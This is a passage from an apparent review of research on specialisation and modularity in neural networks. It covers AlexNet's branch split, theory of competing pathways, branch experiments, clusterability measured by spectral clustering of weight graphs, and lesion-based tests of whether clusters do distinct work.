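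Related features would gather more easily if modules competed for whole images instead of single features. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for inputs through a routing rule that selects one group at a time. The selected group has to learn all the features needed to classify an image, so those features develop together. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, the groups specialised in related kinds of image, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. AlexNet instead sends every image through both branches.

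### Starting weights and the size of training steps

Two newer results show that Shi and colleagues' conclusions depend on how training begins and how large its steps are. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied two pathways with one hidden unit each. For each pathway they defined an imbalance

λ = h² − (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where h is the unit's outgoing weight and the w's are its incoming weights. With very small training steps, λ stays constant. The learning speed depends on

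k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relationship to be learned. If s = 1, increasing λ from 0 to 3 raises k from 2 to about 3.6. When one pathway's imbalance is sufficiently larger than the other's, it can finish learning before the other has properly started. It then carries the whole feature, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

Shi and colleagues' quantity q² − p² is the same kind of imbalance with the sign reversed. It is nearly equal in all their pathways, which helps explain why they found so little concentration at D = 2. The shallowness of AlexNet's branches is therefore not a decisive objection to competition. But both branches' starting weights come from the same distribution, so any overall difference in imbalance should be small. As before, a general advantage for one branch wouldn't separate colour features from edge features.

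Large training steps could reverse the concentration. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, point out that Shi and colleagues' equations assume infinitely small steps. Real training uses finite steps, and it can settle in a solution only if the step size is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max measures how sharply the loss curves there.

Kim and Lee calculated the sharpness for pathways in which every layer has the same strength. When a single pathway carries a whole mode, its sharpness is

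D × S^(2−2/D)

When H pathways share the mode equally, the sharpness is multiplied by H^(2/D−1). With two pathways, D = 3 and S = 10, the sharpness falls from about 64.6 to 51.3. The largest stable step size is then about 0.031 for the concentrated solution and 0.039 for the shared one. At step sizes between those values, training can settle only if the pathways share the mode to some extent.

In Kim and Lee's simulations of training with large steps, one pathway first took over, as Shi and colleagues predict. The error then began to oscillate, and the oscillations gradually moved part of the mode to the other pathway. The same thing happened in a three-layer network with a tanh nonlinearity, while small steps left one pathway dominant.

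Kim and Lee also considered pathways of different depths. With small steps, the shallower pathway learns faster and takes most of the mode. InceptionV1's 1×1 branches have one convolutional layer and its 5×5 branches have two, so competition should favour the 1×1 branch for any feature that both can compute. The colour features that Bozoukov found in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d fit this prediction, but the black-and-white-versus-colour units in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a don't, unless they need the larger kernel.

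AlexNet's colour split was still present at the end of training in most of Flachot and Gegenfurtner's networks, although it should have weakened if large steps normally cause branches to share features. Their steps may have been too small to rebalance the colour features, or a limited supply of filters may have held the split in place. Tamura found a stronger split in networks trained on fewer images per step, but Kim and Lee analysed training that uses all the data at every step, so their theory does not directly cover the effect of using fewer images. To test whether rebalancing happens in a real convolutional network, researchers could train copies of AlexNet from the same starting weights with several step sizes and measure the colour split throughout.

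## Experiments that control the branches and the tasks

AlexNet's designers divided the network to fit it onto two graphics cards, not to study specialisation. Other researchers have built smaller networks in which they could choose the branches, tasks and connections. Their experiments address three possible causes of specialisation: the branches' designs may suit different tasks, the tasks may be easy to separate, or the branches may be unable to exchange much information.

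### Branches with different designs

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop paper, describes experiments with Gabor patches, which are striped patterns that fade out towards the edges. Each image was 32 × 32 pixels and contained a patch with a random angle and size. The researchers also added a random constant to every pixel and called the image's average value its colour. The images had only one channel, so this "colour" was average brightness, and the experiments don't directly test AlexNet's split between colour and brightness.

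The first network had to estimate each image's angle and average brightness. It had a convolutional branch and a smaller branch with only fully connected layers. The researchers expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task, which probably requires edge detection, and the fully connected branch to suit the simple averaging needed for brightness. A linear output layer combined the two branches. With both branches off, that layer has only its biases and gives the same answer for every image, which provides a baseline that uses no information from the image.

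The table gives the average squared error on the angle task for this network and for three versions with identical branches. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Branches and training | Intact | One branch alone | Other branch alone | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different, both tasks at once | 0.0074 | 0.0074 (convolutional) | 0.3367 (fully connected) | 0.3367 |
| Identical, both tasks at once | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
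| Identical, alternating every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical, alternating every 10 epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

When the branches were different, the convolutional branch was as accurate on its own as the whole network, and the fully connected branch was no better than the baseline. For brightness it was the other way round. This happened in all ten runs.

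Changing how much each task counted towards the training error didn't alter the allocation of tasks to branches. Even when the researchers trained the network on a single task, it used only one branch. So the tasks probably didn't have to compete for branches. Each may have gone to the branch that learned it faster, regardless of the other task.

Differences in branch design can therefore produce a very regular split, which supports the idea that kernel size matters in InceptionV1. They can't explain the split in AlexNet, because its two halves have the same design. The Gabor experiment doesn't isolate convolution as the cause, because the convolutional branch had four layers of weights and the fully connected branch had two. Linear pathway theory predicts that a shallower branch learns faster, so the difference in depth may have contributed to the split.

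### Identical branches

The researchers next trained networks with two identical convolutional branches to estimate angle and size. They concluded that the tasks consistently went to different branches over five runs, although both branches sometimes contributed to the angle task.

Their figures are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They labelled whichever branch was better at the size task "conv 1", and they report an angle error of 0.0498 with conv 1 and 0.2724 with conv 2. If these errors were measured with only the named branch switched on, the branch that was better at size was usually better at angle too, so one branch did most of both tasks. If they were measured with the named branch switched off, the tasks did mostly go to different branches.

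The standard deviations, 0.0832 and 0.1229, are large for such averages. They are consistent with one branch doing the whole angle task in four runs and the other branch doing most of it in the fifth, though other combinations are possible. So even on the favourable reading, one network in five may have handled both tasks in the same branch.

Five runs are also too few to show that tasks tend to settle in different branches. If each task settled in one of the two branches at random, half of all networks would have a split, and the chance of a split in at least four out of five would be 6/32, or 19%. Linear pathway theory gives no reason to expect tasks to separate.

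### Teaching the tasks in turn

The third experiment used the same two tasks and identical branches, but trained the network on one task at a time. When the tasks alternated every epoch, only one branch handled the angle task, and the researchers again report that different branches handled angle and size. If this happened in all five runs, the probability of getting that result by chance is 1 in 32.

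When the tasks alternated every ten epochs, both branches contributed to both tasks. On the angle task, the better branch alone achieved about 84% of the intact network's improvement over the baseline, and the other about 37%. Switching every 20 epochs didn't reduce specialisation further. The researchers concluded that slower alternation makes branches share tasks.

However, the networks that alternated slowly also had an error of 0.0835 on the angle task, about 13 times that of the networks that alternated every epoch. Their branches may have shared the task because neither had finished learning it, and further training might have concentrated the task in one branch.

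To prevent forgetting, the researchers used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for an earlier task, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They used both with every alternation schedule, so these methods alone can't explain the difference between schedules. But elastic weight consolidation may have had a larger effect when the network spent ten epochs on one task. Both branches could have started learning that task, and the penalty could then have kept both involved in it.

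A simple check would be to lesion the fast-alternating networks early in training, when their angle error is still 0.0835. If both branches already contribute, the sharing is probably a stage of learning. If only one does, the schedule is a better explanation.

### One objective, two pathways

The Gabor networks had to give two separate answers, but *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues, 2021) used a single objective. It trained residual networks to predict their own later representations of a video from their earlier ones. This is self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels.

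One version had a single pathway, and the other had two identical pathways of ten blocks each. The two pathways split after the first convolutional layer and joined at the end, and each had half as many channels as the single pathway.

Bakhtiari and colleagues compared the networks with recordings from mouse brains. In mammals, the ventral visual pathway mainly supports recognition and the dorsal pathway mainly supports the perception of movement, although the division is less clear in mice than in primates. For each pair of short video clips, the researchers calculated how similar a network layer's responses to the two clips were, and how similar a brain area's were. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities across pairs in the layer matched the pattern in the brain area.

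The network with one pathway resembled the ventral areas much more than the dorsal ones. In the network with two pathways, one resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. New classifiers were then trained on each pathway's output. Those using the ventral-like pathway were better at classifying small photographs, and those using the dorsal-like pathway were better at judging which of four directions a field of dots was moving in. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the classifier using the dorsal-like pathway was still right just under 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These tests measure what information a pathway provides, not how much the original network relied on it.

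Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that prediction requires representing both an object's shape and its motion. These representations are hard to combine because the one for shape should stay the same when the motion changes, and vice versa. A network with a single pathway represents shape at the expense of motion.

The network's objective made a difference. When the researchers trained the same two-pathway design on the same videos to name the action in each one, both pathways became ventral-like, so parallel pathways and suitable images were not enough to produce this division. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the action networks also had a lower learning rate, more training epochs and 256 videos per step instead of 40. The number of videos per step might matter, because the number of images seemed to affect Tamura's colour split.

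The action networks may also have divided in a way this comparison can't detect. In Tamura's networks, even branches with very different filters tended to treat the same pairs of images as similar.

In a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) first trained one pathway to estimate the viewer's own motion, then trained both pathways together on prediction. The pretraining determined which role each pathway took. Pretraining one of AlexNet's branches in a similar way would test the proposed feedback loop.

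### Faces and objects in an unbranched network

Separable tasks can produce specialised units even without branches. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects and found that it largely separated the two tasks. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

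In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) lesioned this network, an unbranched VGG16 that distinguished 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. For each task, they selected the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed performance. Switching off the face filters reduced face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%, and switching off the object filters reduced object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%.

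Some of this damage occurred because the researchers chose the filters that mattered most. The stronger evidence for specialisation is that the two tasks depended on different filters. The separation was incomplete, though. The network could still recognise many faces without its face filters, whereas guessing among 1,714 people would be right about 0.06% of the time. But in the Gabor networks with different branches, removing one branch left the network unable to do that branch's task.

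Miao and Dobs then retrained the damaged network. Its accuracy recovered fully on both tasks, even when they kept the face and object filters switched off. The trained network had relied on these filters, but other units could learn to take over their role. Miao and Dobs didn't identify those units, so the network may have developed a new group of face units or spread the work more widely.

Faces and objects are also easier to separate than colour and edges. The training images came from two different collections, and each image belonged to one task, but AlexNet's branches process the colour and edges of the same photograph, and the network uses both to choose one label. The face and object result makes it more plausible that an ordinary network contains separate groups of units, but it is weaker evidence that those groups would specialise in colour and edges.

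### How little communication is enough?

Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between two halves of a recurrent network, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The 2025 version of their study used halves of 25 units for its main test. Let p be the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist. Two halves of n units then have 2n² connections inside them and 2pn² between them, so a share of 1/(1 + p) is inside. Random rewiring would put half the connections there, and the difference is the modularity score:

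Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

| Q | Fraction of connections present (p) | Connections each way, 25 units per half | Connections each way, 100 units per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 110 | 1,765 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 69 | 1,111 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 6 | 101 |

Networks with Q above 0.4 count as very modular, but these networks were only weakly specialised until Q approached its maximum of 0.5, when specialisation rose sharply. As the table shows, the same Q allows about 16 times as many connections in the larger network. When the halves had separate inputs, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections, so a Q threshold from one network may not apply to a network of another size.

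Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the network and trained a new classifier to identify each digit from the activity of one half. Second, they trained a classifier on both halves and measured how much worse it became when they switched one half off. Third, they kept one digit the same, changed the other and checked how similar a half's activity remained.

They rescaled each result so that 0 meant no link between a half and a digit and 1 meant a perfect link. Suppose a classifier reading half A identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 28% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled results are (0.91 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.9 and (0.28 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.2, and half A's preference for the first digit is 0.7. If half B has the opposite preference, −0.7, the network's specialisation is

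|0.7 − (−0.7)|/2 = 0.7

If half A instead identified both digits perfectly and half B identified neither, both preferences would be 0, and so would the specialisation. Studying the identical Gabor branches requires this kind of score, because it would distinguish branches that share the work from one branch that does it all. But it can miss other divisions of labour. When each half had its own output, one often mainly determined the decision while the other supplied context, and Béna and Goodman point out that their measures don't count this as specialisation.

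Specialisation depended on the tasks as well as the connections. When the two digits were often the same, the halves didn't specialise, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when each half received letters from a different part of the alphabet. They also specialised more with a shared output layer than with separate outputs that competed to give the answer. AlexNet has the shared arrangement, since its third layer combines both branches.

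AlexNet, by contrast, gives both branches the same image. When Béna and Goodman gave both halves both digits, specialisation was much weaker but didn't disappear. It then depended mainly on the size of the halves, and appeared at about the size where one half was too small to identify both digits by itself. This supports the idea that a shortage of filters helps to cause AlexNet's colour split. Training copies of AlexNet with more first-layer filters in each branch would test this, because the split should weaken once a branch has room for both kinds of filter.

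Restricting connections alone may do little to encourage specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports that forcing a network's weights into separate groups reduced accuracy and didn't give the groups meaningful roles, but that making groups compete for inputs did give them such roles.

The timing of communication also affects specialisation. Béna and Goodman found that when the halves had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It then levelled off if the inputs stayed the same, but kept falling if they contained changing noise, because each step brought new information to share. A similar drop when AlexNet's cards exchange their maps could explain the subtler pattern in its later layers. By contrast, Tamura's branches stayed separate, and their colour split became more consistent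 with depth.

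## Finding groups of units from the weights alone

AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, so researchers already have two groups of units to compare. In an ordinary network, where each unit can take input from every unit in the previous layer, they have to find the groups first. One approach is to look for units that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. A network's clusterability is how well it divides into such groups. Much of the evidence comes from a group at UC Berkeley, which published its first results in 2020 and replaced them with a new version in 2021. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) brings this work together.

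### Turning a network into a graph

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) treats a convolutional network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges whose weights represent the strength of each connection. Each unit is a node, and the edge between two units in neighbouring layers has a weight equal to the sum of the absolute values in the kernel that connects them. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel whose nine values are all 0.1 or −0.1 gives an edge weight of 0.9. In a fully connected network, the edge weight is the absolute value of the single weight between two units.

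Many networks also apply batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's average response, divides by the standard deviation, and then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a constant. This changes how strongly the kernel affects the unit, so Hod and colleagues multiply the edge by

γ/√(σ² + ε)

where σ² is the variance of the unit's response and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γ = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the factor is about 0.25, and the edge of 0.9 becomes 0.225.

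Building this graph requires no images. The graph leaves out the input, the output and any fully connected layers of a convolutional network, and its edges don't depend on the signs of the weights. Units in the same layer have no edges between them, so two colour filters can end up in the same group only through their connections to the same units in the next layer.

### The normalised cut

Once a researcher has divided the nodes into groups, the cut between two groups A and B is the total weight of the edges that run between them. A group's volume is the sum, over its nodes, of the weight of all the edges at each node. Edges inside the group therefore count twice and edges that leave it count once. The normalised cut is

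Ncut = cut(A, B)/volume(A) + cut(A, B)/volume(B)

Each fraction is the share of a group's connections that lead out of it. With more than two groups, there is one fraction for each group.

In an earlier example, two colour filters and two edge filters connected to four second-layer units. Each colour filter had weights of 3 to units 1 and 2 and weights of 1 to units 3 and 4, and the edge filters had the reverse. As a graph, this network has eight nodes, and the edge weights at each node add up to 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8.

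| Group A (group B is the rest) | Cut | Volumes | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colour filters, units 1 and 2 | 8 | 32 and 32 | 0.5 |
| One colour filter, one edge filter, units 1 and 3 | 16 | 32 and 32 | 1.0 |
| One colour filter alone | 8 | 8 and 56 | 1.14 |
| All four filters | 32 | 32 and 32 | 2.0 |

The third row shows why the volumes matter. Separating a single filter from the rest cuts no more raw weight than separating colour from edges, but all of that filter's connections lead out of its group, so the normalised cut is more than twice as large.

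### Spectral clustering

Eight nodes can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, few enough to check one by one, but a real network has far too many possible divisions to check. *Fast communication-efficient spectral clustering over distributed data* (2019) explains that minimising the normalised cut is intractable when every node must belong wholly to one group. If the node labels can instead be any real numbers, the problem reduces to finding eigenvectors. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) notes that standard linear algebra software can do this efficiently.

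To find k groups, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Write the edges in a table, A, with a row and a column for every node.
2. Divide each row by its total and subtract the result from the identity matrix. If D is the diagonal matrix of row totals, this gives the graph Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per node, that L multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
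4. Use each node's k numbers as its coordinates, and gather nearby nodes into k groups with a standard method such as k-means.

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector can always be a list of equal numbers, which doesn't distinguish any groups. The second eigenvector is the useful one for finding two groups. In the example, it is 1 for the colour filters and units 1 and 2, and −1 for the rest. For a colour filter, the weighted average over its neighbours is (3 + 3 − 1 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Subtracting this from the filter's own value of 1 leaves 0.5, so the second eigenvalue is 0.5. No division into two groups can have a normalised cut below the second eigenvalue, so dividing colour from edges is the best possible division.

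This method also avoids the false division that can appear in a plot of singular vectors. In the earlier table where every colour filter had a weight of 3 to every second-layer unit and every edge filter had a weight of 1, the second eigenvalue is 1, the value for a layer pair with no groups. By contrast, AlexNet's first two convolutional layers have no connections between cards, so the second eigenvalue of their graph is exactly 0 and the algorithm would recover the two branches. That would be a useful check on the software, but it would only find branches already known from the architecture.

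Depth makes the search harder. Suppose 13 convolutional layers are joined by 12 sets of weights, each with the same total, W. Separating the first six layers from the last seven cuts only one set. The volumes are 11W and 13W, so the normalised cut is 1/11 + 1/13, or about 0.17. Splitting the network into two equal streams that run through all the layers would give a lower normalised cut only if less than about 8% of the weight ran between them. The algorithm may therefore group neighbouring layers even when a researcher is looking for branch-like groups.

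Hod and colleagues analyse their clusters one layer at a time, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They call a cluster's units within one layer a subcluster. They also tried clustering each layer separately, using only its connections to the layers on either side. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and Hod and colleagues used 32 for networks trained on ImageNet and 16 for smaller ones.

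### How clusterable are trained networks?

A normalised cut is hard to interpret without a baseline. Filan compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones and found the trained ones typically more clusterable. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, and a network with a few large weights and many small ones may be easier to divide even if the large weights are in random places. A stricter baseline is the same trained network with its weights shuffled within each layer, which keeps their sizes and changes only their positions. Trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffled versions too.

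The experiments covered fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and several models trained on ImageNet. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) concludes that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are "often highly clusterable". A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions without its groups being nearly separate. For example, if 45% of a network's weight ran between two equal groups, compared with 48% in the shuffled versions, the difference could be statistically reliable even though the network was far from having branches.

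Pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training, makes the comparison harder because the positions of the zeros it leaves can create groups on their own. Filan used two kinds of shuffle for pruned fully connected networks. One moved all the weights, including the zeros, and the other moved only the surviving weights among the positions they already occupied. If pruning removed every weight of 1 from the colour and edge example, the two groups would have no connections between them and a normalised cut of 0. Shuffling all the weights would usually break up the groups. Shuffling only the surviving weights would change nothing, because they are all 3, so this test would find no extra clustering due to their sizes.

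A network can have few connections and still be hard to divide into groups. The Berkeley group found that pruned networks were more clusterable than random networks with the same number of zero weights, so the positions of the remaining weights also mattered.

Dropout also made fully connected networks much more clusterable in the 2020 results. This is surprising, because dropout switches off units at random, which might push a network to spread each function across many units.

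The group also tried to make the tasks easier to divide. It gave some fully connected networks two images side by side, and some convolutional networks two images in separate colour channels. These tests resemble Béna and Goodman's, in which each half of a network had its own digit, but here nothing in the architecture kept the two images apart. Filan considers the paired-image results less conclusive than others do.

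### Can the comparison be trusted?

Shuffling destroys groups, but it also evens out the differences between units with strong connections overall and units with weak ones. The colour and edge table with real groups and the table with false ones contain the same 16 numbers, eight 3s and eight 1s, so each is a possible shuffle of the other. The table with false groups has a second eigenvalue of 1, the highest possible, and most shuffles would lower it. A network with large differences in strength between its units could therefore look less clusterable than its shuffled versions, even if it had some real groups.

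In a convolutional network, the shuffle can also err in the other direction. Suppose half the 3 × 3 kernels consist of nine weights of 3 and the other half of nine weights of 1, so the edges are 27 or 9. Shuffling the individual weights gives each kernel a mixture, and most edges then lie between about 15 and 21. This makes the shuffled graph much more uniform and so harder to divide. The original could divide more cleanly than the shuffled graph even if its strong kernels were in random places. Shuffling whole kernels would be a better control because it would keep the edges at 27 and 9.

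Rescaling is a more basic problem. As with the singular vectors, a researcher can scale up a ReLU unit's responses and scale down its outgoing weights to match without changing what the network computes. If someone does this to both edge filters in the example by a factor of ten, all their outgoing edges shrink to a tenth. Their incoming weights don't appear, because the graph leaves out the input layer. The division between colour and edges now has a cut of 4.4 and volumes of 28.4 and 6.8, so its normalised cut rises from 0.5 to

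4.4/28.4 + 4.4/6.8 ≈ 0.80

although the network gives the same answer for every image.

The batch-normalisation correction only partly solves this. If the incoming weights grow tenfold, so does σ, and the correction cancels the change. But the graph would still change if γ and the added constant grew tenfold while the next layer's weights shrank to a tenth. In practice, weight decay limits the problem because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced.

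Even a perfect measure of clusterability wouldn't show what the groups do. The Berkeley group trained fully connected networks on images of pure noise with random labels. Networks that could memorise the labels were as clusterable as networks trained on handwritten digits, while those that couldn't were not particularly clusterable. Noise with random labels has no colours, edges or kinds of object to divide between groups, so groups in the weights can come from fitting the training data closely, even when the data contain no meaningful sub-tasks.

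Similarly, Béna and Goodman found that moderately strong structural groups in their networks showed almost no specialisation in function. They suggest that this could also be a problem for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which often assumes that structure puts useful limits on function.

### Grouping units by what they do

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and group units that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared four ways of deciding whether two units are similar:

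| Measure | Two units are similar if | Looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their responses vary together from image to image | inputs |
| Input sensitivity | they react to the same small changes in the pixels | inputs |
| Output sensitivity | changing either has a similar effect on the network's final scores | outputs |
| Hessian | the effect of changing one on the network's error depends on the other | outputs |

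They used each measure with and without an adjustment for how strongly individual units vary, which made eight versions. For each version, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used for connections. Here Q compares the share of similarity inside groups with the share expected by chance.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits. The networks differed in weight decay, dropout or an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them towards zero. The researchers discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy and compared the rest with 500 untrained ones.

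Before starting, the researchers predicted that dropout would lower Q, weight decay would hardly affect it, the L1 penalty would raise it, and all the measures would broadly agree. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q the most, weight decay also raised it, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect.

The number of groups barely changed with dropout, so the increase came from greater similarity inside each group. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout turns units into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. For example, if a layer of 64 units contained 16 copies each of four unrelated units, Q would be about 0.75. The layer would have only four distinct functions, but a researcher might mistake the groups of copies for four specialised modules. Lange and colleagues suggested that the same copying may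 explain why dropout made the Berkeley group's weight graphs more clusterable.

The measures based on inputs mostly produced similar groupings of units, as did those based on outputs, but the two kinds of grouping had little in common. For example, in an image classifier, a unit for yellow and a unit for straight edges may respond to different photographs but may both raise the score for "school bus". Measures based on inputs would put these units in different groups, while measures based on outputs might put them in the same one.

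The output measures already agreed with each other in many of the untrained networks, so their agreement isn't good evidence that training created modules. The input measures agreed only after training.

This disagreement affects the search for a colour group in an unbranched network. The name "colour branch" in AlexNet describes the inputs its filters respond to. A weight graph uses both a unit's incoming and outgoing connections, so it can mix the two kinds of similarity. Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activity, weighting each edge by the squared rank correlation between two units' responses over a set of images. These graphs are closer to a description of inputs, and they can connect units in the same layer or in any two layers. But unlike the weight graph, they depend on which images are chosen.

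Lange and colleagues tested only small networks on handwritten digits, and they say it isn't obvious that this task has a meaningful modular solution. Their finding about copies could also matter for convolutional networks, but someone would have to measure how common such copies are in them.

### Training networks to form groups

If ordinary training produces only weak groups, researchers can try to encourage stronger ones. The normalised cut is awkward to train on directly because it changes abruptly when a unit moves from one group to another. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian change smoothly with the weights, so researchers can penalise the smallest ones instead. In the colour and edge example, if the weights between groups are x and the weights within them are 3, the second eigenvalue is 2x/(3 + x). Reducing x from 1 to 0.5 lowers this eigenvalue from 0.5 to about 0.29.

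Filan tested a clusterability penalty on small fully connected networks. He also tried initial weights that already favoured groups, in fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and VGG networks. In the fully connected networks, which were trained to recognise digits, these methods increased clusterability with little loss of accuracy. That is encouraging for anyone who wants networks that are easier to divide into parts, but recognising digits is an easy task, and the loss could be larger on ImageNet.

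Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) argued in *Seeing is Believing* that networks lack modules because the units in an ordinary layer can be reordered freely, so training does not favour placing related units near each other. Their method gives every unit a position in space and penalises long connections, and it produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks. Branches also make a unit's position matter, but by removing connections instead of penalising them.

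Noise can have a similar effect without any reference to position. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with three hidden layers had to learn four independent functions of their inputs. The weights formed modules when the noise in each unit grew with the unit's activity, but not when the noise was the same size regardless of activity. The nonlinearity and the biases also seemed to be necessary. The test for modules was the number of Laplacian eigenvalues near 0, since a graph with four separate parts has four eigenvalues of exactly 0. The groups could be checked because this task had a known right answer, but a photograph doesn't divide into independent problems in this way.

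Whether sparsity helps may also depend on the number of tasks. The L1 penalty had little effect in Lange and colleagues' networks, which learned one task, but *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) links the same kind of penalty to functional modules in networks that learn several. The paper identifies important units by how sensitive the outputs are to them, so it defines modules by outputs.

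Other recent results are less favourable to weight graphs. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) tried clustering by weights and by gradients and reports that neither helps with modularity. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* defines its groups independently of the weights. In the simplest version, the competing groups are equal blocks of units, fixed before training, and the training objective encourages the network to use all of them about equally. Because the weights are unconstrained, strong connections may run between blocks that handle different kinds of image. Spectral clustering of the weights could then miss a division that is obvious from which blocks are active.

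## Testing whether the groups do different work

Strong connections within a group of units don't show that the group has a job of its own. Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialised to the extent that particular groups of units each carry out a sub-task that a person could understand. Checking every group by hand would take too long, so they used two automated measurements. They switched groups off in trained image classifiers and measured how much performance fell, and they measured how strongly a single image could excite a whole group.

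Hod and colleagues started by imagining a network that divides its work perfectly. Each group of units carries out only one sub-task, no other group does that sub-task, and good performance requires every sub-task. Removing any group would therefore harm performance, and the units in each group would respond to related features of the image. The researchers therefore measured each group's importance, which is how much performance depends on it, and its coherence, which is how consistently its units respond to some shared feature.

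### Measuring importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues ran spectral clustering on weights or correlated activity, from either the whole network or one layer at a time, and tested the resulting subclusters. They skipped subclusters that had only one unit or included every unit in the layer.

To measure importance, they lesioned a subcluster by setting all the weights into and out of its units to zero:

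importance = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy after the lesion

They measured coherence in three ways:

| Measure | What it is | Result for a coherent group |
|---|---|---|
| Class range | the largest loss of accuracy on any class after a lesion, minus the smallest | high |
| Visualisation score | the total size of the group's responses, before the ReLU, to an image optimised to excite the whole group | high |
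| Output entropy | how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes when given that image | low |

For example, if a lesion lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on dogs and 2 on cars, its class range is 28. A lesion that lowers accuracy by 16 points on both does the same average damage but has a class range of 0.

The entropy is −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …), where each q is the probability the network gives one class. With ten classes, a network that gives each a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of about 2.3. If it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.5.

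Class range and output entropy can detect only groups that matter more for some classes than others. The visualisation score doesn't have this limit, so a group of filters for red could score highly even if red objects were equally common in every class.

Hod and colleagues illustrated coherence with a task that has an obvious division. They placed two half-width handwritten digits side by side and trained fully connected networks to give the last digit of their sum. The network has to combine the two digits somewhere, but in the first layer almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image. Random groups showed a weaker preference. The result is encouraging, although they presented it only as pictures, without a score.

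### Comparing each group with random ones

Lesioning a large group is likely to harm a network whichever units it contains, and some layers are more sensitive than others. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They ranked the 20 groups, with rank 1 for the most important or coherent, and converted the subcluster's rank to a percentile:

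p = (rank − 0.5)/20

The possible percentiles are 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. For a network with n subclusters, the Fisher statistic combines them:

F = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If clustering were no better than random choice, all 20 ranks would be equally likely. The expected value of F would then be

−(1/20) × (ln 0.025 + ln 0.075 + … + ln 0.975) ≈ 0.98

With an unlimited number of random groups, it would be exactly 1.

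The logarithm makes first places count for much more than last places. A subcluster in first place contributes 3.689 to the sum, and one in last place contributes 0.025. Suppose a network has four subclusters, two in first place and two in last place. Their percentiles are 0.025, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.975, so

F = (3.689 + 3.689 + 0.025 + 0.025)/4 ≈ 1.86

This is nearly twice the chance value, although half the subclusters are the worst in their comparisons.

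To get a p value, Hod and colleagues compared 2nF with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The four subclusters in the example give a p value of about 0.06. Eight subclusters with the same even split between first and last place give about 0.02, which would count as significant in the study. A significant result therefore means that a network has more highly ranked groups than expected, even if its groups are no better than random ones on average. They say this and consider such a result a success, because they wanted to know whether clustering could find any specialised groups.

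For the smaller networks, they trained five copies of each and averaged the p values. They then calculated a combined p value, which is the probability that five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average that low. If the five p values averaged 0.2, the combined p value would be 1/120, or about 0.008. For ImageNet, they used a single pretrained copy of each network.

The effect measure describes the size of the difference from random groups. It is the average, over all subclusters, of

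2x/(x + μ)

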